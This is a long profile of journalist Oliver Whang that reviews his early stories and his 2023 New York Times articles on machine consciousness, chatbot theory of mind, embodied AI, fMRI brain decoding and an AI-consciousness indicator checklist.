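# Oliver Whang: his career in journalism and his science reporting for The New York Times

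## Who Oliver Whang is, his education and his first reporting, to 2020

Oliver Whang is an American journalist based in Boston who has reported on science for The New York Times and on addiction and public health in Appalachia. He interned at NPR in 2019, and his first article for the Times appeared in February 2020. He later became a reporting fellow on the paper's Science desk, a fixed-term job for early-career journalists.

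In 2023 he wrote several articles for the Times on artificial intelligence and the mind. Some concern consciousness, or subjective experience, and others concern large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. He then worked freelance, and by February 2026 he was a doctoral student in philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### Princeton and NPR

According to a biography from the Heising-Simons Foundation, a philanthropy that gave him a journalism prize in 2026, Whang grew up in New Jersey and earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Princeton University. The biography does not give his graduation year or mention student journalism, so it is unclear whether he was still an undergraduate when he began to publish.

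In 2019 he interned with "Invisibilia", which the Heising-Simons Foundation describes as a radio programme and podcast about human behaviour. The biography does not name any episode he worked on, but three written stories for NPR carry his name. *Oliver Whang*, an author page on the site of KUOW, a Seattle public radio station, lists all three. Local stations republish NPR's stories, and several have copies of these three on their sites. The author page has no biographical note, but the intern and the author are very likely the same person, because the name, employer and year all match.

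The first of the three stories, from late July 2019, is about a creamy orange-pink sauce served at American teppanyaki steakhouses, where a chef cooks on an iron griddle at the table. The sauce is called white sauce, shrimp sauce or yum yum sauce, and many diners think it is a Japanese classic. In *Yum Yum Sauce* (2019), republished by the San Francisco station KQED, Whang asked food experts about it. Nancy Singleton Hachisu, who has written three Japanese cookbooks, had not heard of it in Japan and, after Whang described it, called it "basically pink mayo". Elizabeth Andoh, who had lived in Japan for half a century and ran a culinary programme, said that nothing like it belonged to any Japanese steakhouse repertoire she knew. Polly Adema, who directed a food studies programme in California, thought its origins were unclear and wondered whether it came from a liking for mayonnaise in both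 countries. Whang also asked 15 restaurants for the recipe, and all of them refused.

The case for an American origin rests mostly on the fact that the specialists knew of no Japanese source. Nobody in the story could name the cook who first made the sauce. KUOW's summary calls its roots "firmly American", but Whang was more tentative, writing that "it appears" the sauce is not Japanese.

The sauce's later American history is much better documented. KQED's copy describes Chuck Cutler, a diner who spent a decade asking restaurants for the recipe and being told it was a Japanese secret. He finally found a bottled "vegetable sauce" in a Florida grocery store, worked out a version from the list of ingredients and put it on a website, where the comments had reached 229 pages. It also describes Terry Ho, the owner of more than 20 restaurants in the American South, who began bottling his own version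 about ten years earlier and was selling it in around 30,000 grocery stores. Ho hoped to make it "the next ranch", but Cutler had tried it and was not impressed.

The second story, from 2 September 2019, is more ambitious. KLCC's *'I'm Just For Animals'* (2019) follows Amir Khalil, an Egyptian-born veterinarian with the Vienna-based charity Four Paws International, as he tries to move 47 animals out of a failing private zoo in Rafah, Gaza. Khalil first assessed the zoo in March 2018, a few months after its owner tried to sell three lion cubs online to pay for food. In January 2019, four cubs froze to death in one night. Khalil negotiated an evacuation with Jordan, Israel and Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, but at the end of March, amid protests and a rocket attack, Israel closed the crossing and sent him back to Jordan.

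He returned on 4 April, and Israel gave him three days. This time Hamas's agriculture minister forbade him to move the animals. On the morning of 7 April, Khalil waited outside a hotel for three hours to catch Yahya Sinwar, the group's leader in Gaza, and argued that allowing the rescue would make Hamas look better to Palestinians and to the world. According to the story, the matter was settled within 15 minutes of the end of their talk, and Hamas gave him 12 hours to get the animals out. Four Paws later released some of them into the wild in Jordan. The lions and baboons went to sanctuaries there and in South Africa.

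Much of this appears to rest on Khalil's word. The story quotes no Hamas or Israeli official on the negotiations, and the zoo owner's defence, that the blockade of Gaza had left him without money, comes from Middle East Eye. Besides the rescue, Whang described Gaza's poverty, the limits on leaving, and the residents who asked Khalil why he could not take them out along with the animals. "The animals were being saved, but the people were stuck," he wrote. NPR returned to the interview during the later war in Gaza, when OPB's *Some animals from a Gaza zoo are now displaced along with their owner* (2024) repeated Khalil's 2019 remark to NPR that an animal "has no passport, has no nationality".

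The third story is lighter and is about the Yule log that American television shows at Christmas. Whang's *Gather ‘Round The Screen To Enjoy The Warmth* begins in 1966, when Fred Thrower, president of the New York station WPIX, had three hours of Christmas Eve airtime to fill and thought of a looped video of a fireplace. It ends with *Fireplace for Your Home*, a video that had become one of the most popular on Netflix. The copy from NPR (2019) is dated 24 December, less than seven weeks before his first Times article was in circulation.

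### The bird medics of New Delhi

That article was "Meet the Bird Medics of New Delhi". It had been published by 9 February 2020, when Organikos' blog post *Heroics & Urban Birds* (2020) quoted its headline and opening. The Independent, a British newspaper, reprinted it on 26 February as Whang's *The plight of Delhi’s black kites* (2020), with a New York Times copyright line and the narration changed from past to present tense. The Heising-Simons Foundation confirms that Whang wrote it, identifying his first Times article as the one about two bird medics in New Delhi.

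It opens in a cramped basement in Wazirabad, a district of the city, where Mohammad Saud is examining an injured black kite, a brown scavenging bird of prey. Its wing has at least two broken bones and snapped tendons and muscles. "This is a gone case," Saud says, and puts the bird back in its cardboard box. The next bird is also beyond saving. Around him are fourteen more boxes, each with a kite that he, his brother Nadeem Shehzad and their young employee Salik Rehman have collected that day from the city's animal hospitals. The three men run Wildlife Rescue with a part-time veterinarian, and Whang reported that it was treating more than 2,000 birds of prey a year.

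The strings of paper kites injure the birds. Kite flying is a popular pastime in India, and it became a symbol of national pride in New Delhi after independence in 1947. Many fliers use manja, a cotton thread coated with crushed glass, to cut rivals' strings in neighbourhood contests. The thread is nearly invisible in the air and cuts whatever runs into it. Each year it kills about a dozen people in the city, including motorcyclists and children, when it falls and wraps around their necks. It also slashes the wings of thousands of birds, mostly in the mild weather of late summer and autumn. The city banned manja in 2017, but street markets kept selling it. Whang wrote that 90 percent of the black kites the brothers collected had manja wounds, and that about half of those died of gangrene or infection.

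The article then goes back to 1997, when the brothers were in high school and found a kite tangled in manja near their home in Old Delhi. They took it to the Charity Bird Hospital, which is inside a temple of the Jains, a small religious community committed to *ahimsa*, or nonviolence toward all living things. The hospital refused the bird because black kites eat meat, which Jains do not handle on temple grounds. Jains also do not put animals down, even badly hurt ones. Whang interviewed one of the hospital's veterinarians, Nidish Bharadwaj, who had tried feeding birds of prey cheese and soybeans and found that this was not enough.

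The brothers, who are Muslims and eat meat themselves, took the refusal personally. "It hit us somewhere inside," Shehzad told Whang. They carried the bird back to where they had found it. Over the following years, local veterinarians helped them learn to clean and bandage wounds and to feed the birds raw buffalo meat by hand. They also began to collect the kites that the Jain hospitals could not keep. Birds that recover go to cages on the roof, three flights up. The largest cage has an open top, so a kite can leave once it is able to fly out.

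The last part of the article describes the strain on the brothers' finances and family life. They bought more than 500 pounds of meat a month and paid for it and everything else with money from the family business, which makes liquid-soap dispensers in the same basement. They sometimes spent more than 12 hours a day on the birds. Shehzad's wife, Tabassum, who sometimes helped with the feeding, told Whang that her husband was "ruining his life" and that she might not have married him had she known. Shehzad did not dispute this, saying, "We have destroyed our family life." By the end of the article, the money was almost gone and the brothers might have to shut down.

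Whang keeps himself out of this story, unlike the one about the sauce, where he recounts his own phone calls and emails. He also attributes claims carefully. He states as fact that the government turned down the brothers' grant applications for "a variety of bureaucratic reasons", but presents the suspicion that Shehzad's religion and the birds' diet had something to do with it as Shehzad's own. The history is less certain than it reads, because it depends on the brothers' memories. A later NPR story, Michigan Public's *The story of two bird-saving brothers in India gets an Oscar nom* (2023), dates the hospital's refusal to 1995 and the founding of Wildlife Rescue to 2010, while Whang gives 1997 and about 2000. The founding dates may differ by a decade because one counts from the first birds the brothers treated and the other from the formal organisation. The totals are also estimates. Whang's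 article gives 20,000 kites in 20 years, and NPR's gives nearly 26,000 in 12 years.

### "All That Breathes"

The brothers became much better known through "All That Breathes", a 97-minute documentary in Hindi and English, directed by Shaunak Sen, that the International Documentary Association lists under 2022. The Heising-Simons Foundation says the film features Whang's article, but Sen's idea for the film predates the article. Sen told Michigan Public that he was sitting in a Delhi traffic jam one evening in 2018 when he saw a bird drop out of the sky. At home he searched online for what happens to birds that fall in the city and found Shehzad and Saud. He began filming in January 2019 and continued for three years.

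Whang's article therefore came out during the period the film covers, about a year into the shoot, while the brothers were struggling to find donors. The foundation's biography has no detail on how the article appears in the film.

In 2022 the film won the Grand Jury Prize at the Sundance festival and the Golden Eye, the top documentary award at Cannes. In 2023 it became the second Indian film nominated for the Oscar for best documentary feature. By then, according to Michigan Public, "media exposure" had brought in donations that helped build a proper bird hospital across the street from the brothers' basement. An article in the Times may well have contributed, but Michigan Public does not single out any one report.

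### National Geographic

Whang was writing for National Geographic by the autumn of 2020. On 5 October, three days after President Trump announced that he had tested positive for COVID-19, Whang and Elliott (2020) reported on a mask survey in *Poll finds more Americans than ever think we should wear masks*. The magazine and the polling firm Morning Consult had surveyed 2,200 Americans over the weekend. Some 92 percent said they wore a mask when they left home, and 74 percent said they always did, a share that had risen by nearly a quarter since a similar poll in July. More than six in ten said they had come to look more favourably on people who wore one. The margin of error was 2 percent, but the poll relied on people's own accounts of what they did, and by then 44 states required masks in some situations.

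The article, which he wrote with Kennedy Elliott, is a short news item without the scene-setting of the New Delhi piece. It has no author note, but the Heising-Simons Foundation lists National Geographic Magazine among the publications Whang has written for, so the byline is unlikely to belong to a different Oliver Whang. The foundation doesn't say when he wrote for the magazine.

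## Joining the Times Science desk and writing about machine minds, 2022 to March 2023

### The fellowship

Whang probably joined the Science desk in about June 2022. The Heising-Simons Foundation confirms that he was a reporting fellow on the desk but does not say when, so the date is an inference.

The Times began its fellowship programme in 2019, and a fellowship on the Science desk lasts a year, according to NYU Journalism's *Newly graduated SHERP student the fifth to be awarded NY Times fellowship* (2026). Ahmed (2023) reported in *More than two dozen fellows join NY Times 2023-'24 class* that the fifth class had 27 members and was due to arrive in June 2023. If the fourth class kept the same calendar, it arrived around June 2022 and finished a year later. Whang fits best in the fourth class, since his article of 6 January 2023 opens with a laboratory visit in October 2022. This isn't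 conclusive, because he had written for the Times in 2020, before he was a fellow, and could have started the article as a freelancer.

The earliest dated description of Whang's beat comes from *'Consciousness' in Robots Was Once Taboo. Now It's the Last Word*, a Spanish-language summary from Mexico of his article of the same name. In it, on 22 January 2023, Carmona (2023) called him a Times reporter on science and health, so AI was one subject within a broad beat.

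The Times picked the fifth fellowship class from thousands of candidates. The two most recent Science desk fellows whom NYU Journalism mentions both came from the university's science journalism programme. Whang's biography lists only his philosophy degree and no training in science journalism.

### Hod Lipson's conscious robots

The January article, reprinted by the Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times, is about Hod Lipson, an Israeli-born mechanical engineer who directs the Creative Machines Lab at Columbia University and wants to build conscious robots. Lipson told Whang that early in his career he could not admit to this aim. In the early 2000s he was an assistant professor at Cornell University, working on machines that could notice a broken part or faulty wiring and change their behaviour to compensate, much as a dog that loses a leg learns to walk again. He remembered being advised, "Don't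 talk about the c-word; you won't get tenure", so he disguised the topic. He got tenure and in time began to use the word openly. By the time Whang visited, he was calling consciousness "the" question and ranking it above curing cancer because, he argued, a machine as conscious as a human could cure cancer itself.

Lipson had told much the same story in 2019, in Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?*, though with a different emphasis. There he said the taboo came from the vagueness of the subject. Roboticists saw themselves as serious people, and consciousness was "too fluffy" for them. Both reasons could be true. The earlier interview suggests that Whang's chronology is a little off, because he wrote that Lipson had begun to say the word aloud "over the past couple of years", but Lipson was already doing so in Quanta about three years before the visit. Whang quotes no former colleague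 on how strong the taboo was, so that part of the story rests mainly on Lipson's memory.

Lipson defines consciousness more narrowly than most people do. Whang gives the philosopher Thomas Nagel's well-known description, that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, and comments that even this can feel unclear. He explains that most engineers skip the philosophy and choose a functional definition, which identifies consciousness with something a system can do. Lipson wanted a definition that was "totally buildable", and settled on the ability to imagine yourself in the future.

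On this view, consciousness comes in degrees. The least conscious organisms sense only where they are. More conscious ones can imagine where their bodies will be, and those more conscious still can imagine what they might later imagine. Humans, octopuses and rats differ in how far into the future they can imagine themselves. Lipson said "we're doing the cockroach version," placing his own robots near the bottom of the scale.

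The robot does this with a self-model, a simulation of its own body that it learns for itself. Engineers usually write such a model by hand. Quanta Magazine explains how a robot can learn one, using the example of an arm that Lipson's lab presented in early 2019. The arm, which could move in four independent ways, made 1,000 random movements over some 30 hours and recorded where its tip ended up each time. Lipson compared this to a baby's babbling. A deep-learning algorithm, which finds patterns in large numbers of examples, then used these records to learn how the arm's movements affected the position of the tip. With that model, the arm could pick up small balls and drop them in a cup, and write letters with a marker, without being trained specifically for either task.

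The researchers then swapped in a deformed part. The arm's tip should have landed within four centimetres of its target but landed 16 centimetres away. The mismatch showed that something had gone wrong with the body, and the arm corrected its model with about a tenth of the babbling it had first needed. Lipson had been after this resilience since his time at Cornell. He told Whang that people would come to trust their lives to robots, which were already used in surgery, food manufacturing and transport, and that they had to be able to cope with damage.

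One of two other robots Whang describes from the lab was an early machine with four hinged legs and sensors on a black body. It moved about, recorded how its sensor readings changed, built a stick-figure simulation of itself and refined it to match its body better. It then worked out in simulation how to move forward and applied the method to its real legs. Whang wrote that it "had figured out how to walk without being shown how to walk". This appears to be the starfish-shaped robot of 2006 that Quanta Magazine describes more modestly as having taught itself to "flop forward on a tabletop". Lipson told Quanta that computers were too weak at the time for the robot to start from nothing, so his team gave it some rules of physics in advance. Whang leaves out this help, which makes the achievement sound somewhat larger than it was.

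The other robot, the lab's newest, was a two-jointed arm on a table. Lipson and Boyuan Chen, a former lab member who was by then at Duke University, had recently described it in the journal *Science Robotics*. Cameras around the table gave the arm video of its own movements. It started with no information about its position in space, and within a couple of hours it could distinguish itself from its surroundings. "It has this notion of self, a cloud," Lipson said.

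Few people would dispute that these machines learn useful models of their bodies, but it is less clear that this has much to do with consciousness. In 2019 Lipson was fairly modest about the connection. He granted that philosophers might reject his definition of self-awareness, but defended it because he could measure it by checking the robot's self-model against one an engineer had written by hand. He also said it was "completely a leap of faith" to believe that the work would eventually reach human-level cognition. He sounds more confident in Whang's article, where he predicts that such machines will one day understand their own nature and thoughts, and says that this leads to emotions. Whang does not mention the earlier caveat, or the comparison with hand-written models, which is probably the best argument for Lipson's definition.

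### The objections Whang included

Whang found people who disagreed with Lipson. Antonio Chella, a roboticist at the University of Palermo, thought consciousness was impossible without language. He was building robots that talk to themselves about what they see, and one had recently recognised itself in a mirror, a famous test of self-consciousness in animals. Joshua Bongard of the University of Vermont, who had once worked in Lipson's lab, thought consciousness needed the right kind of body as well as mental activity. He makes "xenobots", clusters of linked frog cells that a programmer can control. He argued that living things have intelligence at every level, since cells evolved to serve tissues and tissues to serve the whole animal, while a robot arm with a clever program has no comparable lower levels.

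Chella would add language and Bongard would add living or at least layered matter, but in the article neither disputes that engineers could in principle build a conscious machine. The more basic worry is that a robot might have a perfect model of its body, and use it to plan years ahead, without there being anything it is like to be that robot. Nagel's description leads to this worry, and Whang comes close to it when he asks whether self-awareness is enough, but he quotes nobody who raises it against Lipson. On the other side, he quotes Thomas Sheridan, an emeritus professor at MIT, who expected consciousness to turn out to be a certain process and to seem less mysterious as brain science advanced. He also notes that some philosophers and neuroscientists, including Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland, hold functional theories of their own.

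In the summer of 2022, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious and deserved to be treated like a small child. Lipson dismissed the claim because the chatbot was only running code written to complete a task, and said, "It's a bit like cheating." Whang responds in one of the few places where he argues in his own voice: "But with so much disagreement, who's to say what counts as cheating?" His reply is fair, because Lipson's robots run code too. Lipson could answer that his machines have a model of themselves and LaMDA had none, but that settles the matter only for people who already accept his definition of consciousness.

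Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, expected people to build a robot that many consider conscious before they agree on what consciousness requires. They would then have to decide on its rights without knowing whether it had any claim to them. He proposed "the design policy of the excluded middle", under which engineers build a machine only if everyone agrees on whether it matters morally. Building a machine whose moral status is disputed risks serious harm, because people may wrong a conscious robot by treating it as a tool, or sacrifice human interests for nothing by giving rights to an unconscious one. Robert Long, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also wanted AI development to go more slowly.

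Schwitzgebel and Long both conceded that caution could hold back more resilient and useful AI. Chella thought that robots with humanlike consciousness were not close, and Lipson said he was worried but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. He also admitted to "the hubris of wanting to create life". Carmona misread this part of the article and reported that Schwitzgebel agreed with Lipson that the risk was worth taking. The San Juan Daily Star's shortened reprint, *‘Consciousness’ in robots was once taboo. Now it’s the last word*, ends at Lipson's remark about cheating. It includes the dispute over definitions but omits the ethical discussion and does not mention Schwitzgebel or Long.

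The full article ends in the lab, where Lipson and a graduate student, Yuhang Hu, watch a robot arm twist at random. They discuss covering it with a box so it has to learn its shape by bumping into things, as a blind person might. Whang writes that the two men sat there "thinking, or appearing to think". The joke applies to the scientists the doubt people have about their machines, since an observer sees only behaviour in either case.

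### Do chatbots have theory of mind?

The January article mentions chatbots only in its passage on LaMDA. Less than three months later, they were Whang's main subject. *Can a Machine Know That We Know What It Knows?* (Whang, 2023), published on 27 March, looked at a claim by Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, that large language models had developed theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. This claim is separate from any claim about consciousness, since a system might have that ability without having any experiences. Discussing a different experiment with ChatGPT, Kosinski said "I don't claim that it's conscious", according to *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (Gilson, 2023), an article from Kosinski's business school.

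Psychologists test for theory of mind in children with false-belief tasks. In the best-known one, the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally isn't looking. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the marble is there. A child who considers only where the marble is will answer "the box". Children usually learn to distinguish another person's belief from reality at around four or five. In another version, the Smarties task, a candy box has pencils inside, and the child has to realise that a newcomer will expect candy.

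Kosinski turned such tasks into short written stories. Whang reported that Kosinski gave 40 variations to 10 language models and asked what the characters believed and what they would do. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in November 2022, attributed false beliefs correctly 90 percent of the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, did so 95 percent of the time.

Gilson gives lower figures, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and nearly 90 percent for GPT-4, and compares GPT-4's performance to a seven-year-old's. Those scores are for 20 variations of the Smarties task, with "similar results" on the Sally-Anne test. The two accounts are consistent if Whang's 40 stories were 20 of each kind and the models did about ten points better on Sally-Anne, though neither article confirms this. Earlier versions of GPT had done badly, and Kosinski had shelved the project until January 2023, when he tried newer models and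 "suddenly" they began to succeed. He concluded that something like theory of mind had emerged by itself as the models learned language. Researchers at Microsoft ran similar tests and also credited GPT-4 with "a very advanced level of theory of mind".

Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist and one of the critics in Whang's article, tested the claim by making small changes to the stories, and found that even the most advanced models then went wrong. When a story said a container was transparent, the models failed to infer that a character could see inside it. In a version of the Smarties task with a clear plastic box, for example, a newcomer would see the pencils and not expect candy, but a model making this mistake would still answer "candy." The models also had trouble accounting for what one character told another, and sometimes confused being inside a container with being on top of it.

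Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a much larger set of more than 1,000 tests, and the best models passed only about 70 percent. Whang noted that differences in the testing might explain why this result differed from Kosinski's. Sap said that even a 95 percent pass rate would not be evidence of real theory of mind, because the models often rely on "spurious correlations", patterns that happen to coincide with the right answer.

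Ullman's experiments seem more damaging to Kosinski than Sap's lower score. A score of 70 or 95 percent does not show how the model reached its answers. A failure on the transparent box gives some indication, because the change makes the task easier for anyone who is thinking about what the character can see. Gilson reports a related criticism from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, AI researchers at New York University, who suggested that GPT had been trained on articles about these tests and had memorised the answers. Kosinski replied that he had written his stories so that they would be new to the models. That is a good answer to the charge of memorising particular stories, but a model could still have learned the usual plot. The failures on Ullman's versions, which break that plot, show that whatever grasp of belief the models had was fragile, but not that they had none.

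Whang quotes Ullman and Sap but not Kosinski, so readers get Kosinski's results without his defence, which appeared in Gilson nine days later. There Kosinski rejected the phrase "stochastic parrots", a label for models that merely mimic their training data. He argued that a human brain is also made of very simple parts, so the simplicity of an artificial network's parts is no reason to think the network cannot understand anything.

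Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who was among the first to study theory of mind in the 1980s, told Whang that psychologists would never accept a claim about young children based on anecdotes, as seemed to be happening with ChatGPT. "You have to do quite careful and rigorous tests," she said. As a criticism of Kosinski, this is only partly fair, because he put 40 stories to 10 models. Her comparison with general relativity is more useful. She said she had read enough about the theory to know the words, but could not use it to predict anything new because she did not really have it in her head. By that standard, a chatbot should be tested on unfamiliar situations, as Ullman had done.

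Whang placed the dispute within a wider split among researchers. In a 2022 survey of people working on natural language processing, about 51 percent of the 480 respondents thought that large language models could eventually understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49 percent thought they could not. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the test scores in the article are a record of the argument in early 2023, not of what chatbots can do now.

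The article ends by discussing people's habit of seeing minds in all kinds of things. Ullman, who did not rule out machine theory of mind, reminded Whang of a 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of two triangles and a circle. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as people, and one wrote of young lovers and a jealous villain. Whang wrote that people sometimes try to read the minds of things that have none, "at least not minds like our own". He leaned towards the sceptics here, but the last phrase allows that a machine could have a different kind of mind.

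## Articles on brain decoding and on testing AI for consciousness, April 2023 to spring 2024

### Does intelligence need a body?

Whang's "Can Intelligence Be Separated From the Body?" came out on 11 April 2023, about two weeks after his theory-of-mind article. It covers researchers who doubt that a chatbot can be truly intelligent without a body. ISPR's *Embodied AI* (2023), a post on a research news site, reprints the article in full.

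Engineers had begun to connect language models to robots. Embodied, a Pasadena start-up, designed Moxie, a turquoise robot the size of a toddler, to help children with developmental disorders practise communication. Moxie converted a child's speech to text, fed the text to a language model and answered with words and movements. Google's PaLM-E combined visual input with information about its own position, and could open a drawer and pick up a bag of chips.

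Boyuan Chen and Joshua Bongard, who had both worked in Hod Lipson's lab, thought this was the wrong way round. Chen pointed out that babies pick up objects long before they learn language, while these machines start from language. "Slapping a body onto a brain, that's not embodied intelligence," Bongard said. He thought machines could learn their limits only by trial and error in the physical world, so he wanted engineers to start with simple robots and add arms, legs and tools as the robots proved safe. Whang quotes nobody who argues that text alone could be enough. He wrote that chatbots "have minds, in some sense", but he is closer to Bongard in his last line, where he imagines, with a "maybe", that a body might help "a real artificial mind" to emerge.

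### Turning brain scans into text

On 1 May 2023, *Nature Neuroscience* published a study in which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin turned brain activity into running text. Jerry Tang, a doctoral student in computer science, and Alexander Huth, a neuroscientist, led the study. Whang's article on it, *A.I. Is Getting Better at Mind-Reading* (2023), appeared the same day, when he was still a reporting fellow, according to the author's note in Portside's copy. Earlier systems had let paralysed people write or speak, but most relied on implants. The Texas system used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity.

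Three people each spent 16 hours in the scanner listening to "The Moth" and other narrative podcasts, and the researchers built a separate decoder for each. A photo caption in NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary from the US health agency that helped fund the study, describes the people scanned as members of the lab. They were probably more patient and cooperative than most people, and Whang does not mention this.

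Blood flow changes so slowly that a single fMRI image covers up to about 20 words, according to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, so the researchers could not read the words off one at a time. Instead, they generated guesses and checked them against the scans. They first used the 16 hours of recordings to learn how each person's brain responded to particular words and ideas. Huth had noticed a few years earlier that a language model's internal representation of a phrase, which captures its meaning, could predict the brain's response to that phrase. For each new scan, GPT-1, an OpenAI model from 2018, generated a small pool of likely word sequences. The system predicted the brain activity for each sequence, compared the predictions with the real scan and selected the most likely candidate. It repeated this for the next few words until it had a whole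 story.

Whang explains how language models can predict brain activity, but says only that the researchers "effectively reversed the process" to get from scans to words. He leaves out that the language model generates the candidate wording. The decoded text will therefore tend to read smoothly even where the scan contributed little, which affects how impressive the results look.

In one of his examples, a participant heard a speaker describe getting up from an air mattress, pressing their face to a bedroom window expecting to see eyes, and finding only darkness. In the decoded version, someone walked up to the window, opened the glass, stood on their toes and saw nothing. The decoder kept the window and the empty view, but it lost the mattress and the eyes and added the opening of the window.

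Whang gives no overall figure for accuracy. UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) says the decoder's output closely matched the original meaning about half the time, while Scientific American reports that the decoder beat chance at 72 to 82 percent of the points tested in the stories. Both figures can be true because beating chance is much easier than matching closely. The decoder was bad at pronouns and could not recover names. It turned "I don't have my driver's license yet" into a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive.

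Most of this concerns stories that people were hearing, although Whang's opening suggests something more intrusive. He asks readers to think of a tasteless joke they kept to themselves at dinner and to imagine someone listening in, and he writes that the system could translate "private thoughts". In the study's closest test, which was still far from decoding a stray thought, participants silently told themselves a short story. According to the NIH summary, there were five stories, and the researchers could tell from the output which one a participant was imagining.

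The silent films are better evidence for Huth's claim that "We're getting at meaning". Participants watched short animations without speech, and the decoder produced a rough account of the plot, although it had learned only from spoken stories. Whang added that the decoder might have been picking up the viewers' inner description of the film. The two outside neuroscientists he quoted, Shinji Nishimoto of Osaka University and Greta Tuckute of MIT, were favourable. Tuckute said that "in some ways" the study showed that meaning could be decoded from the brain.

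On privacy, Whang reported that a decoder trained on one person failed on another, and that participants could throw it off by thinking about something else. According to the NIH summary, they did this by naming and imagining animals or by telling themselves a different story. Whang concluded that for now AI would have to read minds "one at a time, and with our permission". The evidence supports this, except that people can be pressured to cooperate, so cooperation isn't quite the same as permission. Whang quoted nobody on what the law should do. Tang said at a press briefing that he wanted policies in place before the technology could do "really nefarious things".

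Later research has decoded more than heard stories, but still not the unspoken joke. *Mind captioning* presents a method that generates written descriptions of videos people have watched or are recalling. The paper treats the text as an interpretation, not a literal copy of what is in the mind, and leaves mind-wandering and dreams to future studies. The privacy debate has also become more precise. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* contrasts decoders that read the brain's commands to the vocal tract with decoders that read meaning. The brain barely produces those commands unless a person tries to speak, so a decoder of meaning, like the Texas one, has more potential for surveillance. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* adds that brain data can expose a person's traits or risk of illness without anyone decoding a thought, a danger that Whang's article does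 not consider.

### The consciousness checklist

The New York Times published *How to tell if your A.I. is conscious* on 18 September 2023. If Whang's fellowship had ended in June, he probably wrote it as a freelancer. The NZ Herald reprint carries his byline and a Times credit.

The article is about *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023), an August report by 19 philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. They included Robert Long and Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Whang had quoted in January on the ethics of conscious robots. Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed judging an AI system by how it works inside. They thought its behaviour was a poor guide, because developers can train a system to imitate people even if it works very differently.

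Their method depends on computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computation, in any material, is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The authors adopted this view as a working hypothesis, with differing levels of confidence in it. If it is true, theories about which brain processes accompany consciousness in humans can also be applied to machines. Otherwise, a machine could copy every relevant process in the brain and still have no experiences. The authors drew up a list of 14 "indicator properties" from a group of these theories and some conditions about agency and having a body. A system with more of these properties is more likely to be conscious, but how much more depends on the evidence for each theory and on one's confidence in functionalism.

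Recurrent processing theory supplies one of the simplest indicators on the list. Whang explains the theory through vision, where signals pass from the eyes to the primary visual cortex and then deeper into the brain, like a baton in a relay. On this theory, perception becomes conscious when the deeper regions send signals back, creating a loop. An AI system meets the indicator if it processes its inputs with loops of this general kind. Butlin and colleagues found that existing systems clearly do.

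Global workspace theory is more demanding. It holds that the brain has many specialised parts working side by side, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can use. The space is small, so its contents have to compete for room. Whang's illustration is a person on a pogo stick who can enjoy the view while bouncing, but only with difficulty. The report turns this theory into four indicators:

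- specialised modules that can work in parallel
- a workspace with limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck
- broadcast of the workspace's contents to every module
- attention that depends on the system's current state, so that it can consult one module after another on a complex task

The authors then applied these four indicators to the language models of the time, including GPT-4 and LaMDA. These models are stacks of layers, and each layer reads from a common stream of information and adds to it. The stream looks a little like a workspace, but it is as wide as the model's input, so it probably doesn't form a bottleneck. A more basic problem is that information moves only forward through the stack, so a layer that writes to the stream gets nothing back from it. The authors concluded that there was "only a relatively weak case" that these models had any of the four properties.

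They also examined PaLM-E, the robot system in Whang's April article. Its language model had learned to predict human text, and the part that moved the robot had learned to copy human control. The whole system had never trained on the effects of its own actions, so they found it hard to see how it could have learned to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Bongard similarly argued that a robot has to push against the world and observe it pushing back.

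Butlin and colleagues concluded that no AI system of 2023 was a strong candidate for consciousness. But in the abstract dated 21 August 2023, they wrote that there were no obvious barriers to building "conscious AI systems". By the next day, they had changed this to systems "which satisfy these indicators". The revision is an improvement, because a machine could satisfy every indicator and still not be conscious if functionalism or the theories are wrong.

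Whang's article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted at length, explains how the test works and why people dispute it, but omits the verdict on the systems of 2023 and GPT-4's poor result. The omission is surprising given the headline.

### The objections

Whang raises several problems with the checklist, including that even a perfect list would be hard to apply, because the most advanced AI systems learn for themselves in ways that people often can't interpret. The report acknowledges this difficulty. The problem matters less for the global workspace indicators, since the authors' case against language models depends on their basic design and not on what any particular model has learned.

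Another problem is functionalism itself. Whang compares it to saying that a pinball machine could be conscious if it were complex enough, and notes that other theories treat biology or social life as essential to consciousness. The comparison is memorable but a little unfair, because he writes that functionalism reduces consciousness to information passing around a system. According to the report, its version is also compatible with experience being something beyond the computation.

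The bluntest criticism comes from Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University who co-wrote the report. She told Whang that for its conclusions to mean anything "the theories have to be correct", and added, "Which they're not." The report describes the theories more favorably, as having meaningful support from experiments. Its use of degrees of confidence also partly answers her criticism. Someone who gives even odds to a set of claims implying that a machine is conscious should give roughly even odds to its being conscious. But if all the theories are wrong in the same way, satisfying many of the indicators would be very little evidence of consciousness.

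Whang then asked Long what would follow if a machine had every property on the list and still lacked "the thing that makes it feel like something". Nobody in Whang's January article had raised this worry against Lipson. Long replied that the feeling that something is missing is "kind of a thing that happens whenever you try to scientifically explain" a high-level concept. This is a reasonable warning against trusting the feeling, since people might have it even about a correct theory, but it gives no reason to think that any present theory is correct.

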